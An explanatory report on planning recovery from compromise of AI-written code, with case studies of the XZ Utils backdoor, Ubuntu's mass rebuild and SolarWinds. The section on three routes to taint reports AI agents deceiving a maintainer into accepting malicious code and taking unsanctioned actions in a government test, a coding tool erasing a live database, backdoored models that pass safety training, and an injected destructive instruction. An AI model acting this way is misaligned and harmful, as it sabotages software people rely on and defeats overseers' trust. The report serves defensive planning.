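# Planning to recover from widespread compromise of AI-written software and infrastructure

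## What it means to distrust everything made after a date

Organisations usually plan to recover from a known fault, such as a failed disk or a break-in to one system, by restoring what they lost from a copy. In a widespread compromise, they may not know which parts of their systems are affected. If a hospital or a ministry learned that the AI systems that had written and handled its software for the past year might have altered any of it, its recovery team would have to work out which programs, settings and keys it could still trust, and what it could rebuild from those.

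Nobody knows of any widespread compromise of AI-written code (code generated by a language model, with or without human review). The reasons to plan for one are the amount of such code now in use and a few small-scale demonstrations of how it could be compromised.

### A hospital's booking system

A hospital might let patients book appointments on a website, using a program that a small supplier wrote and the hospital runs on its own servers. The booking system includes the source code, the compiled program, the disk image the hospital uses to set up a new server, the configuration that lists which staff may see which clinics, the cryptographic keys that let a patient's browser confirm it has reached the real site, and a small trained model that predicts missed appointments. Each of these is an *artefact*, which is anything a software process produces and others rely on.

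On 10 March the supplier warns the hospital that the coding assistant the supplier's developers adopted on 1 September may have slipped changes into their work. Nobody has found such a change, but the supplier's code since September is *tainted*, meaning only that an untrusted party may have altered it. The *cut-off date* is the moment after which the hospital treats every artefact of a stated kind as tainted, here 1 September. Different kinds can have different dates. If the assistant gained access to the hospital's own servers only on 15 November, then the keys and server settings from October may be fine even though October's source code is not. The six months or so between September and the warning are the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a compromise to its discovery, which largely determines how much work the recovery takes.

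Distrusting everything made after a date means rejecting a great deal of uncompromised work. The hospital falls back on a date because it cannot tell afterwards which lines the assistant wrote. Sandelin (2026) points out in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* that a function written by a person is identical to the same function written by a model.

The hospital has a backup tape from August in a safe, which a technician tested and then disconnected. This is a *golden copy*, a verified copy of systems or data that is kept for restoring them and stored where an intruder cannot alter it. Restoring from the tape has two drawbacks. Appointments made since August exist only in a database that the tainted program wrote, so the hospital has to carry them forward and check them some other way, by ringing patients if necessary. The August program also lacks six months of security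 fixes. Aitel and Geer (2025) argue in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that AI tools for analysing code have turned every published fix into a public disclosure of the hole it closes. Going back to the August program would reopen holes that attackers could by now look up.

So the hospital will probably want to rebuild by starting from the August source code, adding the fixes after somebody has examined them afresh, and compiling the result. This requires a *build environment*, the machines and tools that turn source code into programs that run. If the supplier's build server installed tainted updates over the winter, the server can turn clean source code into a tainted program. The hospital has to clean the build environment before it can trust any program built there.

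The hospital can compare the program with the source code and the source code with the tape, but at some point it must accept something as sound without further proof and use it to check everything else. This starting point is called the *root of trust*. Here it might be the tape together with a laptop that has been switched off in a cupboard since the summer. Choosing the root is a matter of judgement, and a mistake is serious because a fault in the root passes into everything the hospital rebuilds from it.

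The hospital could avoid some of this with *provenance records*, which are signed statements of where, when, from what and by whom or what an artefact was made. If the supplier provided them, the hospital could establish that one version of the program was built on a particular machine on 20 August, and keep that version. The signature helps only if the suspect assistant had no access to the signing key. Aitel and Geer suggest extending such records to the models, prompts and datasets behind AI-written code. With that information, the hospital might need to distrust only the files the assistant had written or changed, rather than everything made since September.

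### Service, eviction and trust

Recovery from an attack involves three separate tasks. For a hospital, restoring service means patients can book again. Removing an intruder means an outsider no longer has access. Restoring grounds for trust means the hospital can give a reason to believe that each software artefact does what it should and nothing else.

People confuse these tasks because an ordinary accident only requires restoring service. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the tool to erase the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev got the data back with help from the hosting company's support staff. Nothing more was needed, because there was no intruder to remove and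 no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the restored database.

For the hospital, restoring service, removing the attacker and fixing the tainted program are separate tasks. It could restore service within the hour by leaving the program running or by switching to paper. It could change every password, lock out an attacker for good, and still be running a program that the attacker had altered months before. If the supplier's coding assistant was itself at fault, there was no intruder to lock out, and the usual signs that an attack is over, such as closed accounts and quiet network traffic, would not show whether the source code was safe.

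The tasks also compete, because a clinic cannot wait months while engineers establish which artefacts can be trusted. In practice, an organisation restores service first, using artefacts it does not yet trust, and has to keep track of which ones those are.

Reading the suspect code is unlikely to restore trust in it, because reviewers miss many flaws. Sandelin describes a controlled study in which thirty professional developers reviewed a web application containing seven known vulnerabilities. On average they found a third of them. One developer in five found none, and nobody found all seven, even though the flaws were of known types and nobody had tried to hide them. When a recovery team does find a flaw, the team cannot tell from the flaw alone whether it is sabotage or an ordinary bug, because AI-written code contains many honest mistakes. Nolan cites an analysis of 470 proposed changes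 to open-source projects by CodeRabbit, a code-review company, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code.

### How much code AI writes

The highest published figures for AI-written code come from companies that build the models. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* reported. Anthropic kept the figure in an amended prospectus the following week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share in the low single digits in February 2025 and above 80% of merged code by May 2026.

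When choosing a cut-off date, the volume of code matters as much as the share written by AI. Notimérica's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also reports, citing the amended prospectus, that the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer contributes as much code in one quarter as in more than eleven years at the old pace. Although lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, they give a fair idea of how much someone would have to re-examine. If a company in Anthropic's position took three months to detect a compromise, the code in doubt could exceed everything it had written before then.

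Figures from other firms are lower, older and less complete. Aitel and Geer put the AI-written share of new code at Google at 25% at the end of 2024. Sandelin reports that in April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put the share at 20 to 30% in some of the company's repositories, and that GitHub credits its Copilot assistant with 46% of the code in files where developers have switched it on. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Copilot figure excludes files where the assistant was off and Nadella spoke only of some repositories. Google and Microsoft are also not typical firms, and a hospital's or bank's share may well be smaller. Nolan quotes David Loker, a vice-president at CodeRabbit, who expects large organisations to take longer because they have so much old, thinly documented code, which gives an AI tool less to work from.

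A firm's own share of AI-written code understates its exposure. The hospital's booking program runs on an operating system and libraries that outside developers maintain, and many of those developers use AI tools. Sandelin notes that in February 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Code free to up to 10,000 open-source maintainers. A hospital that banned its staff from using such tools would still receive AI-written code with its next update. The ban might also make staff use of AI harder to track, since Sandelin argues that developers keep using banned tools, but without logs. Code review is also declining. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

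### Three routes to taint

AI-written code could be tainted because somebody corrupted the model, because an outsider hijacked a sound one, or because the model misbehaved without an attacker. The cause affects where the cut-off date falls and whether the recovery team can keep using the model.

An attacker can corrupt a coding model by tampering with its training data or its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. In research that Sandelin summarises, Anthropic showed in January 2024 that a model could write sound code in ordinary conditions and exploitable code on a particular signal, and that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a suspect model is safe. Corruption can also happen after the original company has trained the model, when others adapt it to their own use. *Trained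 to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can turn coding agents to malicious ends at this stage.

The hospital's cut-off date would be the day its supplier began using the corrupted version, and everything the model wrote from then on would be suspect. Many other organisations would share that date. Sandelin observes that nearly all coding tools run on three or four underlying models, so corrupting one model could affect every product built on it. A flaw that appears only on a signal would be absent from most of what the model wrote, so Sandelin overstates the damage when he says that every codebase those products touched would contain flaws. But a recovery team could not tell which code was flawed and would have to treat all of it as tainted.

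In a hijacked agent, the model is sound, but an outsider gets instructions to it through something it reads or through the software around it. Sandelin recounts that in July 2025 an attacker planted a destructive instruction in the official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with over 964,000 installations, and that only an error in the attacker's code prevented damage.

That release was public for only two days, so the period to distrust after a hijacking can be short. The team can look for the machines that ran the bad release and the files and keys those machines could access, and leave the rest alone. Once the hijacking is over, the same model can help with the repairs, which would be reckless if the model itself were the suspect.

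The clearest case of a model misbehaving of its own accord comes from a government test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. No one had instructed the agent to do this, and the maintainer refused the code.

UK AISI had run several models on a security challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also reported that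 faulty task instructions had led the agent to conclude in several runs that no permitted solution existed, although in some runs the agent behaved the same way with proper instructions.

Although the agent acted "of its own accord", UK AISI's explanation is that it was pursuing the task it had been given, and nothing in the account points to a hidden aim of its own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used replicas of the original exercise to test one possible excuse, that the model took everything around it for a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A recovery team should therefore treat an agent's written reasoning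 as weak evidence of what the agent was doing.

The motive would have made no difference to the maintainer, since the code was malicious either way. But a recovery team has no break-in from which to date the problem, so the safest cut-off is the day the model first had access. Replacing that model with a rival's may not help much if the rival's behaves in the same way. The problem is also no longer confined to tests. In the July 2026 intrusion involving Hugging Face and OpenAI, defenders had to rebuild systems after AI agents had been inside them.

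No large compromise is known, but that is limited evidence that none has happened. UK AISI wrote that it had "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", which covers agents misbehaving as Mythos 5 did but not corrupted models or hijacked tools. Smaller incidents keep turning up. Notimérica notes that at the end of October 2026 the company behind the code editor Cursor warned of a maliciously modified copy of the Claude Code extension. Tampering can also go unnoticed for a long time. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library found in nearly every Linux system, had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust, and an engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 only because his connections were taking half a second too long.

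## Ubuntu, 2024: deleting and rebuilding every package since one date

The XZ Utils backdoor led to the nearest real example of a rebuild from a cut-off date. Ubuntu, Canonical's version of Linux, was a week from the beta of its next release, 24.04, codenamed Noble. Over the Easter weekend of 2024, its release team deleted the current builds of about 7,000 packages (programs bundled for installation) and began rebuilding them from source, although nobody had found anything wrong with them.

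### How the backdoor reached the build machines

The trusted XZ Utils maintainer who used the name Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the source code bundles that the project published. The malicious code entered the library, liblzma, only when somebody compiled it, according to Debian's security advisory (Bonaccorso, 2024). Ubuntu's *CVE 2024 3094* explains that the build process extracted precompiled code from a fake test file and used it to change functions in the library. On an affected machine, the attacker could then run commands through the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in remotely. The attacker also tried to speed up the code's distribution. In Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1*, someone writing as an XZ maintainer asked Ubuntu to adopt the newer of two malicious versions, presenting it as a bug fix.

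Ubuntu takes many of its packages from Debian, an older distribution run by volunteers. On 26 February, the first malicious version arrived from Debian in the staging area where Ubuntu builds and tests packages before moving them into the main collection. Ubuntu learned of the problem about a month later, on 28 March, according to its first public statement (Ubuntu, 2024).

The malicious version seems to have reached Ubuntu's main collection, although according to Ubuntu's security page it never left the staging area. The publishing history on Launchpad, the system Ubuntu uses to build and distribute packages, includes a deletion from the main collection too, and Watson (2024), a Debian developer, told a Debian mailing list that the version had been there briefly. The rebuild would have been necessary either way, because the build machines used packages from the staging area.

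### Why removing the library was not enough

Restoring the old liblzma made most programs that use it safe to run, because they load the machine's copy when they start, but it would not have undone any changes the malicious version had made to packages while they were being built. Every build uses apt and dpkg, the tools that install packages, to set up the compiler and whatever else it needs, and both tools load liblzma. An Ubuntu developer explained in the Ubuntu forum thread *What's happening in Noble repositories?* that the malicious library had therefore been in the build environment of every package built since 26 February for amd64, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. It could in principle have altered the compiler or added something to the program being built.

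Nobody had seen the library do this, and the part of the code that researchers understood attacked SSH servers, but their analysis had only just begun. Steve Langasek, who ran the rebuild, told colleagues in the release team's chat that the team did not know whether the code had spread, so it was taking the safe path (Ubuntu, 2024). He accepted that the analysis might later show the rebuild was unnecessary, but he wanted to have started early in case it was needed.

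The team's rule can be called *taint by exposure*, meaning that an artefact counts as tainted if it was made where the malicious code was present. A script can apply this rule using only build dates. Searching thousands of compiled programs for evidence of harm would have taken far longer, and the team did not know what such evidence would look like. The drawback is that most, and possibly all, of the replaced programs were fine.

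### Thirty hours from plan to rebuild

On the afternoon of 29 March, Langasek set out a plan for the team to restore the amd64 packages from before the compromise, delete every amd64 package built since, and then rebuild the deleted ones from unchanged source code.

Restoring old packages gave the build machines clean software to build with. The team could not begin from source code alone, because building a compiler requires an existing compiler. Its root of trust was in effect Ubuntu's package collection as it stood before 26 February. (Guix, another distribution, starts from much less, a bootstrap seed of a few hundred bytes.) The team then rebuilt the basic tools in order: first binutils, which turns a compiler's output into finished programs, then the compiler gcc, then glibc, the library that nearly every Linux program relies on. Only then could it rebuild the remaining packages.

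The malicious code only inserted itself on amd64, so the team left the packages for other processors in place. Ubuntu was also in the middle of changing how programs store dates, because the old 32-bit format runs out in 2038. A full rollback would have meant repeating the hardest part of that change for 32-bit ARM processors.

The build machines needed little cleaning. Because Ubuntu lets outsiders submit packages for building, it had long run each build in a temporary virtual machine and deleted it afterwards. In the 30 March chat, which Ubuntu (2024) also keeps online, developers confirmed that the images for those virtual machines did not come from Noble, so they had never contained the malicious library.

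The mass rebuild began shortly before midnight on 30 March, about thirty hours after Langasek announced the plan. An early count had found 7,207 affected packages, but the number to rebuild was 7,172 when the work began. Each package got a "no-change rebuild", in which developers raised the version number and left the program's source alone. Langasek (2024) submitted the no-change rebuild of XZ Utils itself on the morning of 31 March. Canonical explained the decision in Ubuntu's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) and moved the beta from 4 to 11 April, but kept the final release on 25 April.

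### What broke in the meantime

For several days Noble was barely usable on amd64. Many programs come in two parts, one compiled for a particular type of processor and one, such as icons or documentation, that is the same for every processor. The rollback left old compiled parts alongside newer shared parts, and the installer would not install the two together. So people could not install common programs, and automatic builds of Ubuntu's installation images failed.

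The mismatch also delayed the repair. The compiler could not build until somebody removed a conflicting part of Ghostscript, a document-processing tool that the build required. The script that deleted tainted packages also removed the clean replacement for XZ Utils, and Langasek had to restore it. In Ubuntu's *+1 maintenance report and hand-off*, a developer describes the following week as a joint effort to chase missing and failed builds.

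Later in Ubuntu's *What's happening in Noble repositories?*, users reported that updates had removed LibreOffice, the graphical desktop and, on one laptop, the program that connected it to the internet. The change in date formats probably caused some of this, since the same networking program had vanished from developers' machines before the rollback began. All of this happened on an unfinished version that Ubuntu advises people not to rely on. If the malicious library had reached a version that hospitals and banks were running, Canonical could not so easily have deleted 7,000 packages first and replaced them later.

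### Deciding where exposure ends

If everything exposed to the malicious version counts as tainted, there is no obvious place to stop. The shared, processor-independent parts had also come from amd64 machines, but Langasek proposed to scan those for hidden programs rather than delete them. Debian's developers had also used the malicious version to compress source code that Ubuntu then copied. When a colleague asked about those files, Langasek replied that the team did not plan to do anything about them, but that if the question was "should we trust it?", the answer was no. He thought an attack through them was unlikely because it would have needed a second, undisclosed flaw in the program that unpacks them. His judgement is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility, which the team had declined to rely on for compiled programs.

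When a reset takes almost no effort, there is no reason to limit it to systems that were clearly exposed. Sourceware, which hosts the development of gcc and other basic tools, wiped three of its test-build environments on the day the news broke, even though they had no SSH installed for the backdoor to attack (Wielaard, 2024, *Security warning about xz library compromise*).

Progress Linux, a much smaller project based on Debian, assumed a wider compromise than Canonical did. It had run the malicious library on two of its own servers, one of which held a passphrase-protected key for signing packages. An audit of the project's code and packages found no sign of an intrusion, but the maintainers still decided to treat all their data and systems as compromised. Progress Linux's *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) reports that they set up a new computer with no network connection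 on 31 March, used it to generate new keys on 1 April, and had rebuilt the packages for their stable release by 8 April. They listed more tasks remaining than completed, including work for every other supported processor and two older releases.

### Debian checked a sample

Debian had distributed the same malicious versions, but only to users of its development branches. Norwood announced on Debian's news feed that the project had paused processing new packages. Debian's archive team (2024) resumed processing on 31 March after concluding that none of the remaining fixes required a pause. The project also postponed an update to its stable release while it investigated.

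Debian's build machines were harder to clear of suspicion than Ubuntu's because they were permanent and ran each package's build scripts with full administrator rights and little isolation from the rest of the machine. Bastian Blank (2024), a Debian developer, complained that as a result "we don't even know if the buildd hosts are untampered" (a "buildd" is a Debian build machine). PEB (2024), replying for the system administrators, objected to his tone but conceded that they might have to change their priorities.

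Another developer tested Debian's build machines by rebuilding recent security updates on a separate computer and comparing the results with the files Debian had published (Cascadian, 2024, *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*). All eleven packages for the stable release that finished building were identical, bit for bit. If Debian's machines had been inserting code, the two versions should have differed, unless the second computer had the same fault. Cascadian acknowledged this possibility, because the second computer could also have run the malicious library. The test also left out the largest programs, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers. Even as a spot check, it was persuasive, and it gave Debian a reason to keep packages that Ubuntu's rule would have discarded.

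Debian announced no mass rebuild. Its teams divided up the clean-up on a public tracker, which still listed six of twelve tasks as open more than a year later. Several tasks concerned copies of the malicious packages outside the main collection. Deleting a published package does not remove it from disk images already made with it. *Bug#1068107* (Ross, 2024) identified the ready-made cloud images to withdraw, which were every image of the unstable branch since 27 February and those of the testing branch from 5 to 28 March. In April, a user pointed out in Debian's *ISO images with malicious code* (2024) that an installation image on Debian's own site still contained the bad files. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* reports that, more than a year after the discovery, researchers found backdoored Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library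 of ready-to-run software.

### FreeBSD's seven weeks of doubt

FreeBSD, an operating system separate from Linux, had applied a similar rule twelve years earlier. On 11 November 2012 its administrators discovered an intruder on two machines that managed builds of third-party packages. The intruder had used a developer's leaked SSH key and might have had access since 19 September. FreeBSD (2012) told users that it had no evidence of tampering and thought it unlikely, but could not guarantee that any package available between those dates was intact. It recommended that anyone who had installed one consider reinstalling the whole machine.

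FreeBSD could check the files it still held against copies stored elsewhere, which was better than relying on a date. Its source code and published packages matched the copies. One set of packages, prepared for the coming version 9.1, had no outside copy, so the project deleted it and published the files' digital fingerprints to let users recognise any they had downloaded. The comparison could not help people who had installed packages during those weeks, presumably because an intruder could have swapped a file and later restored the original.

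FreeBSD's rebuild took far longer than Ubuntu's. FreeBSD delayed version 9.1 and then released it with only a minimal set of ready-made packages. The project finished restoring its package building in April 2013, five months after discovering the intrusion. The intruder had been on the machines that ran the builds, so FreeBSD had to review the code that controlled them and move it to new hardware before it could trust any new package.

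### Why the rebuild was cheap

Canonical lost only one week, partly because Launchpad had recorded when the malicious version arrived and when Ubuntu had built each package, so Canonical could search by date for the packages to distrust. FreeBSD had to estimate its starting date from traces of the intrusion. Canonical also still had the earlier packages to fall back on, and a build system that could run 7,000 jobs without a person attending to each. It could rely on that build system only because the attacker had not gotten into it.

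Canonical saved the most work because only one project out of thousands had published malicious source code, and everyone knew which one. For the others, Canonical only had to compile the same source again. Even for XZ Utils, developers could return to an older version, 5.4.5, although Jia Tan was already working on the project when that version was released, and Debian left open whether to go back further. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, expected reviewing this one library's code to take several days, according to a statement that RIPE (2024) circulated. If each of the 7,172 packages had needed a review like that, the beta would not have appeared in April. The hospital with the suspect coding assistant would need such a review for every file its supplier had changed since September, because a no-change rebuild would compile any sabotage back in.

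## SolarWinds, 2020–2021: replacing a build system that could not be trusted

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Unlike Canonical, it could not rely on its build machines. Its source code was clean, but an intruder had got into the build environment, so anything compiled there might be tainted again. SolarWinds spent more than a year replacing that environment. Its customers, including US federal agencies, had to work out for themselves how much of their networks to rebuild.

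### Clean source code, tainted product

The intruder planted a program in Orion's build environment that added a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, while the product was compiling. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruder never changed the source repository, where developers keep the code. Reviewing the code there would not have revealed the backdoor.

SolarWinds then signed the resulting file. A software company signs each release with a private key, and its *code-signing certificate* lets a customer's computer confirm that the release came from that company and that nobody has altered it since. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that the malicious file carried SolarWinds' legitimate signature. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the source, but it could not show whether anyone had tampered with the file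 before signing.

Investigators moved the estimated start of the intrusion back as they learned more. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. In October the intruder tested whether code could be slipped into a release, then began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020 and removed it in June. About five months after learning of the attack, SolarWinds reported that the intruder had been inside for at least nine months before the October test, so since January 2019 or earlier.

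The compromise therefore went undetected for almost ten months after the backdoor was first inserted, and for nearly two years after the first known access. For Orion itself, the shorter period is enough, because only five versions contained the backdoor. For passwords and other secrets that the intruder could have read, the cut-off has to be the date of the first known access.

The delay could have been shorter. Two customers had asked SolarWinds for help with problems that the company now thinks may have been connected to the backdoor. It investigated one of the problems with the customer and two outside security firms, but none of them found the cause.

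Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruder went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. For the rest, SolarWinds relied on a sample of records showing which internet addresses the affected servers had looked up. The company had an interest in a low figure, although it said US government estimates were consistent with its own. On these numbers, thousands of organisations had a server they could no longer trust, and fewer than 100 also had an intruder to remove.

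### Checking the product and replacing the certificate

SolarWinds removed the altered versions from its download site and issued updates, according to its *FAQ* (2021). From version 2020.2.4, released on 25 January 2021, it also checked the compiled product against the source code. Its white paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes how engineers traced the compiled program back to the source files used to build it, then compared the digital fingerprints of those files with those of the files in the repository. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers had inserted the backdoor just before compilation, so a repeat of the attack should have produced a mismatch.

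This check relied on the source repository being trustworthy. SolarWinds based its trust in the repository on an investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike and the accountancy firm KPMG, which examined the build environments and old access logs. SolarWinds also gave outside security researchers the code libraries that it believed the backdoor had affected.

The signing certificate was harder to deal with, because SolarWinds had also used it for many products that showed no sign of tampering. Revoking a certificate means that computers should stop accepting any file signed with it, whether or not the file is bad. The company therefore had to rebuild, re-sign and re-release every product that carried the old signature, according to SolarWinds (2021). These included the Orion products, about a dozen other paid products and eleven free tools.

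Customers then had to install the new copies. SolarWinds warned that computers would block fresh installations of the old copies, that antivirus programs might quarantine them, and that the old copies might stop working in tightly secured networks. It offered the replacements even to customers who had stopped paying for maintenance.

The revocation took effect on 8 March 2021, after a postponement that N-able's *Digital Certificate Revocation Date Change* (2020) announced to customers of another part of the business. The altered versions of Orion therefore still had a valid signature for twelve weeks after the attack became public. Revoking the certificate immediately would have protected anyone who had missed the news, but it would also have disrupted thousands of customers before SolarWinds had a replacement to give them. The company could have avoided much of this tradeoff by using a separate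 certificate for each product.

### A build process with nowhere to settle

SolarWinds checked the output of its compromised build environment as a stopgap. By July 2021, it had recreated the environment on Amazon's cloud service with tighter controls. Meanwhile, it was designing a different kind of build system, which produced its first releases between July and October. The company planned to move more products onto the new system during 2022.

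The old build machines had run for long periods, so an intruder could remain on them. The new system creates a fresh environment for each task and destroys it afterwards, much as Ubuntu's build machines already did. SolarWinds considered two commercial services that work this way, CircleCI and GitHub Actions, but rejected both because they let developers define every step of a build. The company had more than 500 engineers and did not want its security to depend on every one of them leaving the checks on. In the new system, developers can decide how to build their products but have no control over how the system verifies them.

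By the spring of 2021, SolarWinds had also begun building each product in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. Separate credentials matter because the intruder had stolen some. If one administrator's password opens every environment, whoever steals it can make the same change in all of them, and the results will still match.

The later design also has three environments, but only two build the product. Developers use the standard environment every day. A validation environment repeats each build without an internet connection, and only a small operations team can access it. A security environment scans the code for known kinds of flaw. Each build environment signs a record of its steps, and SolarWinds can look up whether the same source code produced the same program in both.

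SolarWinds could compare builds by their fingerprints only if building the same code twice produced identical files. Many build tools write the current time into the finished file, which changes its fingerprint. SolarWinds could tell the build tool for its Java programs to leave the time out, but it could not do this for the Windows installers it ships to customers. For its database-monitoring product, which moved to the new system in September 2021, it compared the Java components inside the installer but only recorded the installer's own fingerprint. SolarWinds argues that this is enough because all the code that runs is in those components. But leaving the installer out of the comparison is a gap, because customers often give an installer full control of a machine while it runs.

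### What matching builds prove

SolarWinds' comparison relies on the same reasoning as the Debian developer's test rebuilds after the XZ Utils backdoor, which is that an intruder who controls only one of the environments will cause a mismatch.

The comparison cannot detect a problem that both builds share. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) defines a reproducible build as one that gives identical output when it uses the same versions of the source code and of everything needed to build it. If the source code contains malicious code, both builds will include it and the two will still match.

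SolarWinds' two builds use source code and build instructions from the same GitHub repositories. Both take outside libraries from a single internal store, the only permitted source for anything the company releases. A tainted library in that store would end up in both builds, so they would still match. Two builds of the malicious XZ Utils source would have matched for the same reason.

Comparing builds may not expose a tainted compiler. In its investigative update, SolarWinds wanted to force an attacker to break into several environments that differed from one another. The white paper instead describes multiple identical environments, which are easier to set up and more likely to produce matching files. Identical environments will probably contain the same compiler, though, and if it is tainted, it could insert the same code into every build. A company can reduce this risk by using compilers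 from different sources, but getting identical results then takes much more work.

To protect the shared inputs, SolarWinds also checks whether an outside library has changed without a new version number, which would be a sign of tampering. It scans libraries for serious published vulnerabilities and reviews proposed code changes with automated tools. These measures should catch some attacks, but a list of published vulnerabilities will not include a new backdoor. For the hospital, matching builds would be evidence about its supplier's build server but not about the coding assistant's work.

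SolarWinds' customers also cannot check the builds themselves, as anyone can with Debian's software. They do not have the source code, so they must take the company's word that the builds matched. Cybersecurity Dive reports an expert's view that closed-source companies will adopt reproducible builds more slowly for this reason. *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023) found that much of the software industry considers such builds out of reach for most projects.

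### What CISA told government agencies to do

On 13 December 2020, the day after SolarWinds learned of the attack, CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off a wide range of Orion versions immediately and to report by noon the next day. Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the servers' memory first, because switching a machine off destroys evidence of what an intruder did. CISA also barred agencies from reinstalling Orion until it gave further guidance, even if SolarWinds supplied a fix.

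The original order went much further than replacing Orion. It required agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild all of them from trusted sources, and reset every credential that Orion had used or stored. Because Orion is designed to monitor large networks, an agency that followed the order literally might have had to rebuild much of its network. Canonical applied the same rule, taint by exposure, to its packages in 2024, but rebuilding an agency's working computers is far more disruptive than recompiling packages automatically.

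CISA replaced that part of the order on 6 January 2021. Each agency's new duties depended on what it could show had happened on its network. CISA defined a network as all the machines that shared credentials or a trust relationship with Orion.

| What the agency found | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| It had never run an altered version | Upgrade Orion and tighten its settings; it could keep using the software |
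| It had run an altered version, but a forensic investigation found only the backdoor's first automatic contact with its operators | Report to CISA, change every credential Orion had used, and reinstall Orion on a new operating system before using it again |
| It had run an altered version and the intruder had gone further | Keep the affected servers disconnected, and consult CISA before rebuilding them |

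Delaying the rebuild on the most deeply compromised networks makes sense because an intruder who has accounts elsewhere on the network can return to a rebuilt server, and wiping the server destroys evidence of where those accounts are. In April 2021 CISA gave the agencies with these networks until 16 July to carry out detailed instructions it sent them directly for finding and removing the intruder. The deadline was seven months after the order to disconnect. Agencies that could not meet it had to submit a schedule for the remaining work.

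CISA could sort networks by evidence because the backdoor left traces. The backdoor first contacted one internet domain, and if the operators were interested in a victim, they directed it to another. An agency with good network records could therefore tell whether the attack had gone beyond the first contact. Agencies that could neither investigate nor search for known signs of the intruder had to assume a breach. CISA also required agencies that kept using Orion to store their logs for at least 180 days. That minimum would have been too short for this attack, because in mid-December 2020, 180 days of logs would have reached back only to mid-June, about when the intruder was removing the backdoor from SolarWinds' build environment.

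CISA told agencies to label and isolate any backups that contained an altered version of Orion, so that nobody would restore the backdoor by accident. Agencies could carry Orion's settings over from the old database to the rebuilt server if they followed SolarWinds' instructions. CISA evidently judged the risk acceptable, although the settings had come from a compromised server.

Agencies relied partly on the National Security Agency to vet the replacement software. The NSA examined the minimum version that CISA required and verified that the known malicious code was gone. SolarWinds released that version before it had introduced its new checks, so the NSA's examination was an important reason to trust it.

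CISA still warned that running Orion carried some risk. The intruder had spent a long time with access to its code and could have found ordinary vulnerabilities to exploit later. SolarWinds' investigation gave this concern some support, since the intruder had moved files that the company believed contained source code for Orion and other products. A rebuild could not undo that exposure. CISA also had evidence that the same intruder had entered networks in ways unrelated to Orion, so an agency that had never installed an altered version could not assume it was safe.

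The directive remained in force for five years, until CISA closed it in January 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*. CISA concluded that it had achieved its aims and that changes in practice had made it obsolete, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

### Time, cost and criticism

SolarWinds reported about $61 million in costs from the attack from 2020 to 2023. Its results for the fourth quarter of 2021 list $3.5 million for 2020 and $33.1 million for 2021, after insurance payments. Its results for 2023 show a further $26.2 million for 2022 and a credit of $2.1 million for 2023.

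This figure is a poor guide to the cost of the rebuild. It includes lawyers, investigations, settlements and free consulting for customers, but leaves out the company's new spending on security. CRN's *SolarWinds To Spend Up To $25M On Security Following Attack* reports that the company planned to spend up to $25 million on security projects, insurance and professional fees. Ramakrishna, the chief executive, described this as investment more than repair. The company's accounts also leave out what customers spent on their own investigations and rebuilding.

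The damage to sales was small. Revenue was almost the same in 2021 as in 2020, at about $719 million, and a year after the attack Ramakrishna told Fortune that renewal rates were almost back to their usual level. By 2024, SolarWinds reported annual revenue of $797 million. A supplier with less money might not have survived long enough to finish a new build system.

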